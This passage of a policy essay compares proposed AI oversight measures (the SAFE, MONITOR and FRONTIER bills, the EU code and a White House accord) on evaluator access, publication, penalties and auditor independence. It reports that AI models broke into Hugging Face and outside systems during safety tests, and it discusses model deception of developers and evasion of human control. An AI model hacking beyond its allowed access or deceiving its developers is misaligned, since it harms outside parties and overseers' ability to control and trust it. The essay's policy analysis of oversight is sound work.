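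The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the developer used them internally or released them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for evaluators inside the labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), along with mandatory risk assessments and government power to block risky training. Schiff, the senator behind the MONITOR Act, had already called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

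An evaluator who works at the company could start testing sooner. In the earlier ten-day test, four days of setup and two of reporting left time for 300 attempts. If the evaluator had already connected the previous model to the mock network, setup might take only one day:

(10 − 1 − 2) × 75 = 525 attempts

More importantly, the evaluator could see models that aren't ready for release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own safety tests, so a right to test only finished products would not have helped.

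Evaluators could grow too close to the people they work beside. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same problem with its inspectors stationed at nuclear power plants, so it limits how long each one can stay at a site. AI evaluators could also rotate, although with each move they would lose some of the familiarity that lets them work quickly.

### Publication

Nobody outside the institutes knows whether a developer can edit the institutes' reports. Under FRONTIER's July text, a licensed verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not change the official copy. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version. It could black out trade secrets and details that threatened security, but would have to explain each type of redaction. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general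 could challenge redactions they thought went too far.

In the earlier example, a developer asked UK AISI to leave an unannounced tool out of its report. Under this bill, readers still might not learn about the tool, but they would know that something was missing and why.

The public would have little recourse if officials accepted too many redactions. The bill exempts the assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that Protect Democracy used to sue for the White House's testing framework.

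The other measures offer less. Under the EU's code, developers send their full safety reports to the AI Office and are asked for public summaries only where needed to deal with a risk. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the White House accord: the developer's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The auditor's findings go to the committee, and none of the layers involves showing them to the public or to an institute.

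SB 53 is more useful for tracking changes to developers' promises. If a large developer makes a material change to its safety framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. FRONTIER has a similar rule. Google DeepMind could still move an alert threshold after a model reached it, but if the change was material, the company would have to publish its reason.

Rules for developers can't make CAISI resume publishing, because the White House told it to stop. FRONTIER would partly avoid this problem by requiring developers to publish the verifiers' reports. SAFE relies more on government evaluators, so it would need a separate guarantee that they could publish their findings.

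### Which threats count?

The EU's code takes some of the choice away from developers. It requires them to write risk scenarios, which are much like threat models, and to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has one for manipulation, but a company that follows the code has to assess both.

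FRONTIER covers models that evade human control, a subject the Commerce Department left out of CAISI's 2025 instructions. The bill's sponsors also seem to have paid more attention to deception as they revised it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not count a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident. The July text counts it if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

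But FRONTIER's definition of catastrophe leaves out the hospital gangs. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. If AI enabled 1,500 separate attacks that each did $1 million in damage, none would count, even though the total would be $1.5 billion.

The standard for an acceptable model is also loose. A developer must reduce the risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. In the earlier example, a 4% annual chance of a $1 billion attack has an expected cost of $40 million a year. A model that brought its users $100 million in benefits could pass, even if the people at risk from the attack received none of them.

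Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that only the very largest developers would need a verifier to judge whether their safety practices were adequate. Smaller developers would face a narrower check, in which an auditor would assess whether they had followed their own frameworks. The government would set minimum requirements for those frameworks, but beyond those minimums a developer could pass by keeping weak commitments. The accord's auditors have a similar task, since they assess whether the developer's controls work.

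FRONTIER applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that number but not lower it. This seems backwards. In Anthropic's worked example, developers' methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a model with the same abilities would need only a ninth of the computing power:

10²⁶ ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The newer model would be just as dangerous and fall well below the threshold.

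### Who can stop a model?

The AI Office can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Office will use them.

In the United States, MONITOR would require government approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. SAFE would set safety standards and let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research.

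FRONTIER's powers are narrower. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. Congress would receive a copy of each emergency order, which would make favouritism easier to detect than it was with the June export controls.

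The bill would also create a link between tests and decisions, which the Ada Lovelace Institute found was missing in Britain. A verifier that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, though the secretary would still be a political appointee.

The July bill's ordinary fines might not worry a large company. A developer that refused a verifier access would owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. To fall into the top tier, it must have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years:

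$10 billion ÷ 1,096 days ≈ $9.1 million a day

One violation would therefore add at most about 11% to its daily AI spending. The attorney general could also seek a court order to provide access, which would probably matter more. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and wilfully defying one would be a crime.

Under the accord, an auditor who finds a dangerous model can report it only to people inside the company. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, but the accord creates no legal duties. Internal warnings may not be enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

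New laws may also arrive late. SAFE's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. At UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would meanwhile grow by a factor of:

2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14

Verification under FRONTIER could take as long to begin. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers would have a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence.

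### Would companies share less under compulsion?

Developers volunteer information that a regulator might not know to request, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it told the institutes about known weaknesses in its safeguards. If such disclosures could lead to a fine, company lawyers might want to approve every message first. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry opposition to the auditing and data-sharing rules in the draft that preceded FRONTIER.

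Aviation separates confidential reporting from enforcement. Airlines and pilots must obey binding safety rules, but since 1976 NASA has also run a system through which pilots can report mistakes and hazards. NASA cannot punish anyone, so pilots have less reason to hide things from it. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly.

Governments could do the same with AI. Britain could, for example, give UK AISI a legal right to test models, leave penalties to a different body, and protect developers that report their own weaknesses. Some informal conversations would still be lost, but voluntary schemes can also deter companies. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies that join the White House's voluntary process may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. A company can avoid those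 questions by staying out, an advantage it would lose if everyone had to take part.

### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to approve that developer's work. This problem would be especially bad in AI because there are few clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five leading developers, so an auditor that offended one could lose about a fifth of the market.

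The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a field experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, auditors working under this system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

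FRONTIER adopts some of these protections. It bans auditors and large developers from having a financial interest in each other, and payment for the yearly audit can't depend on the result. Licensed verifiers must also show they are independent of the AI industry. Officials could order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings, much as the researchers repeated measurements in Gujarat. But the developer would still choose and hire its own verifier. Random assignment and a central fund would be easy to arrange for five companies, and the Gujarat results suggest they are worth adding.

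Supporters hope that verifiers will also have to answer for their mistakes. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised FRONTIER in a statement on Capitol Releases and called for verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Yet the July text would protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence. The immunity might persuade more firms to enter a risky business, but it would also remove one of their strongest reasons to be thorough.

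The accord's auditors have fewer known protections. The accord requires them to be independent, but developers have to find them by the end of the year. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force may also let industry leaders create their own body to set safety and security standards. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up a similar body, whose inspectors review every plant. But a government regulator can still shut a plant down if the industry's own checks fail.

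### Do rules favour the largest companies?

Large developers can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than smaller rivals can. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

Experience with financial audits suggests a partial answer. After the Enron scandal, Congress required auditors to examine listed companies' financial controls, and small companies complained that the cost fell hardest on them. Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies in 2010.

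FRONTIER also puts the heaviest duties on the largest companies. A developer needs a licensed verifier only if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. The yearly audit applies to developers with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Published rules like these are fairer to a start-up than the White House's secret framework.

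The exemptions could be too generous, though. A company that spent $5 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would avoid the audits because of its low revenue. If it used the model only for its own research, it might never earn enough to be audited, even if the model was more dangerous than anything on sale. Basing the audit requirement on what a model can do would close this gap, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the requirement applied.

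### Who would do the work?

If an evaluator cost $400,000 a year, CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for 25 people, or five for each leading developer, with nothing left for computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a required test is effective only if the agency can keep up with every release. If CAISI fell behind, requiring it to test every model before sale would lead to either long delays or superficial tests.

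FRONTIER would leave the detailed rules to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The July text creates this office in a single line among its definitions, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations and would also license verifiers, review incident reports and settle disputes over redactions. The office could charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

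A larger fee could pay for the rest. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, which let the agency hire more reviewers and decide on new medicines faster. Critics worry that the money makes the agency too friendly to the industry. But a compulsory fee is safer than an auditor's contract, because a company can't withhold the fee after a bad result.

Private verifiers would spare the government some hiring, but they would have to recruit from the same small group of experts. The EU's code generally requires developers to use independent outside evaluators, but it already allows for a shortage by exempting developers that search and find nobody qualified. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five companies to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. UK AISI has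 shown that a government can recruit such a team, though on a much larger budget than CAISI's.
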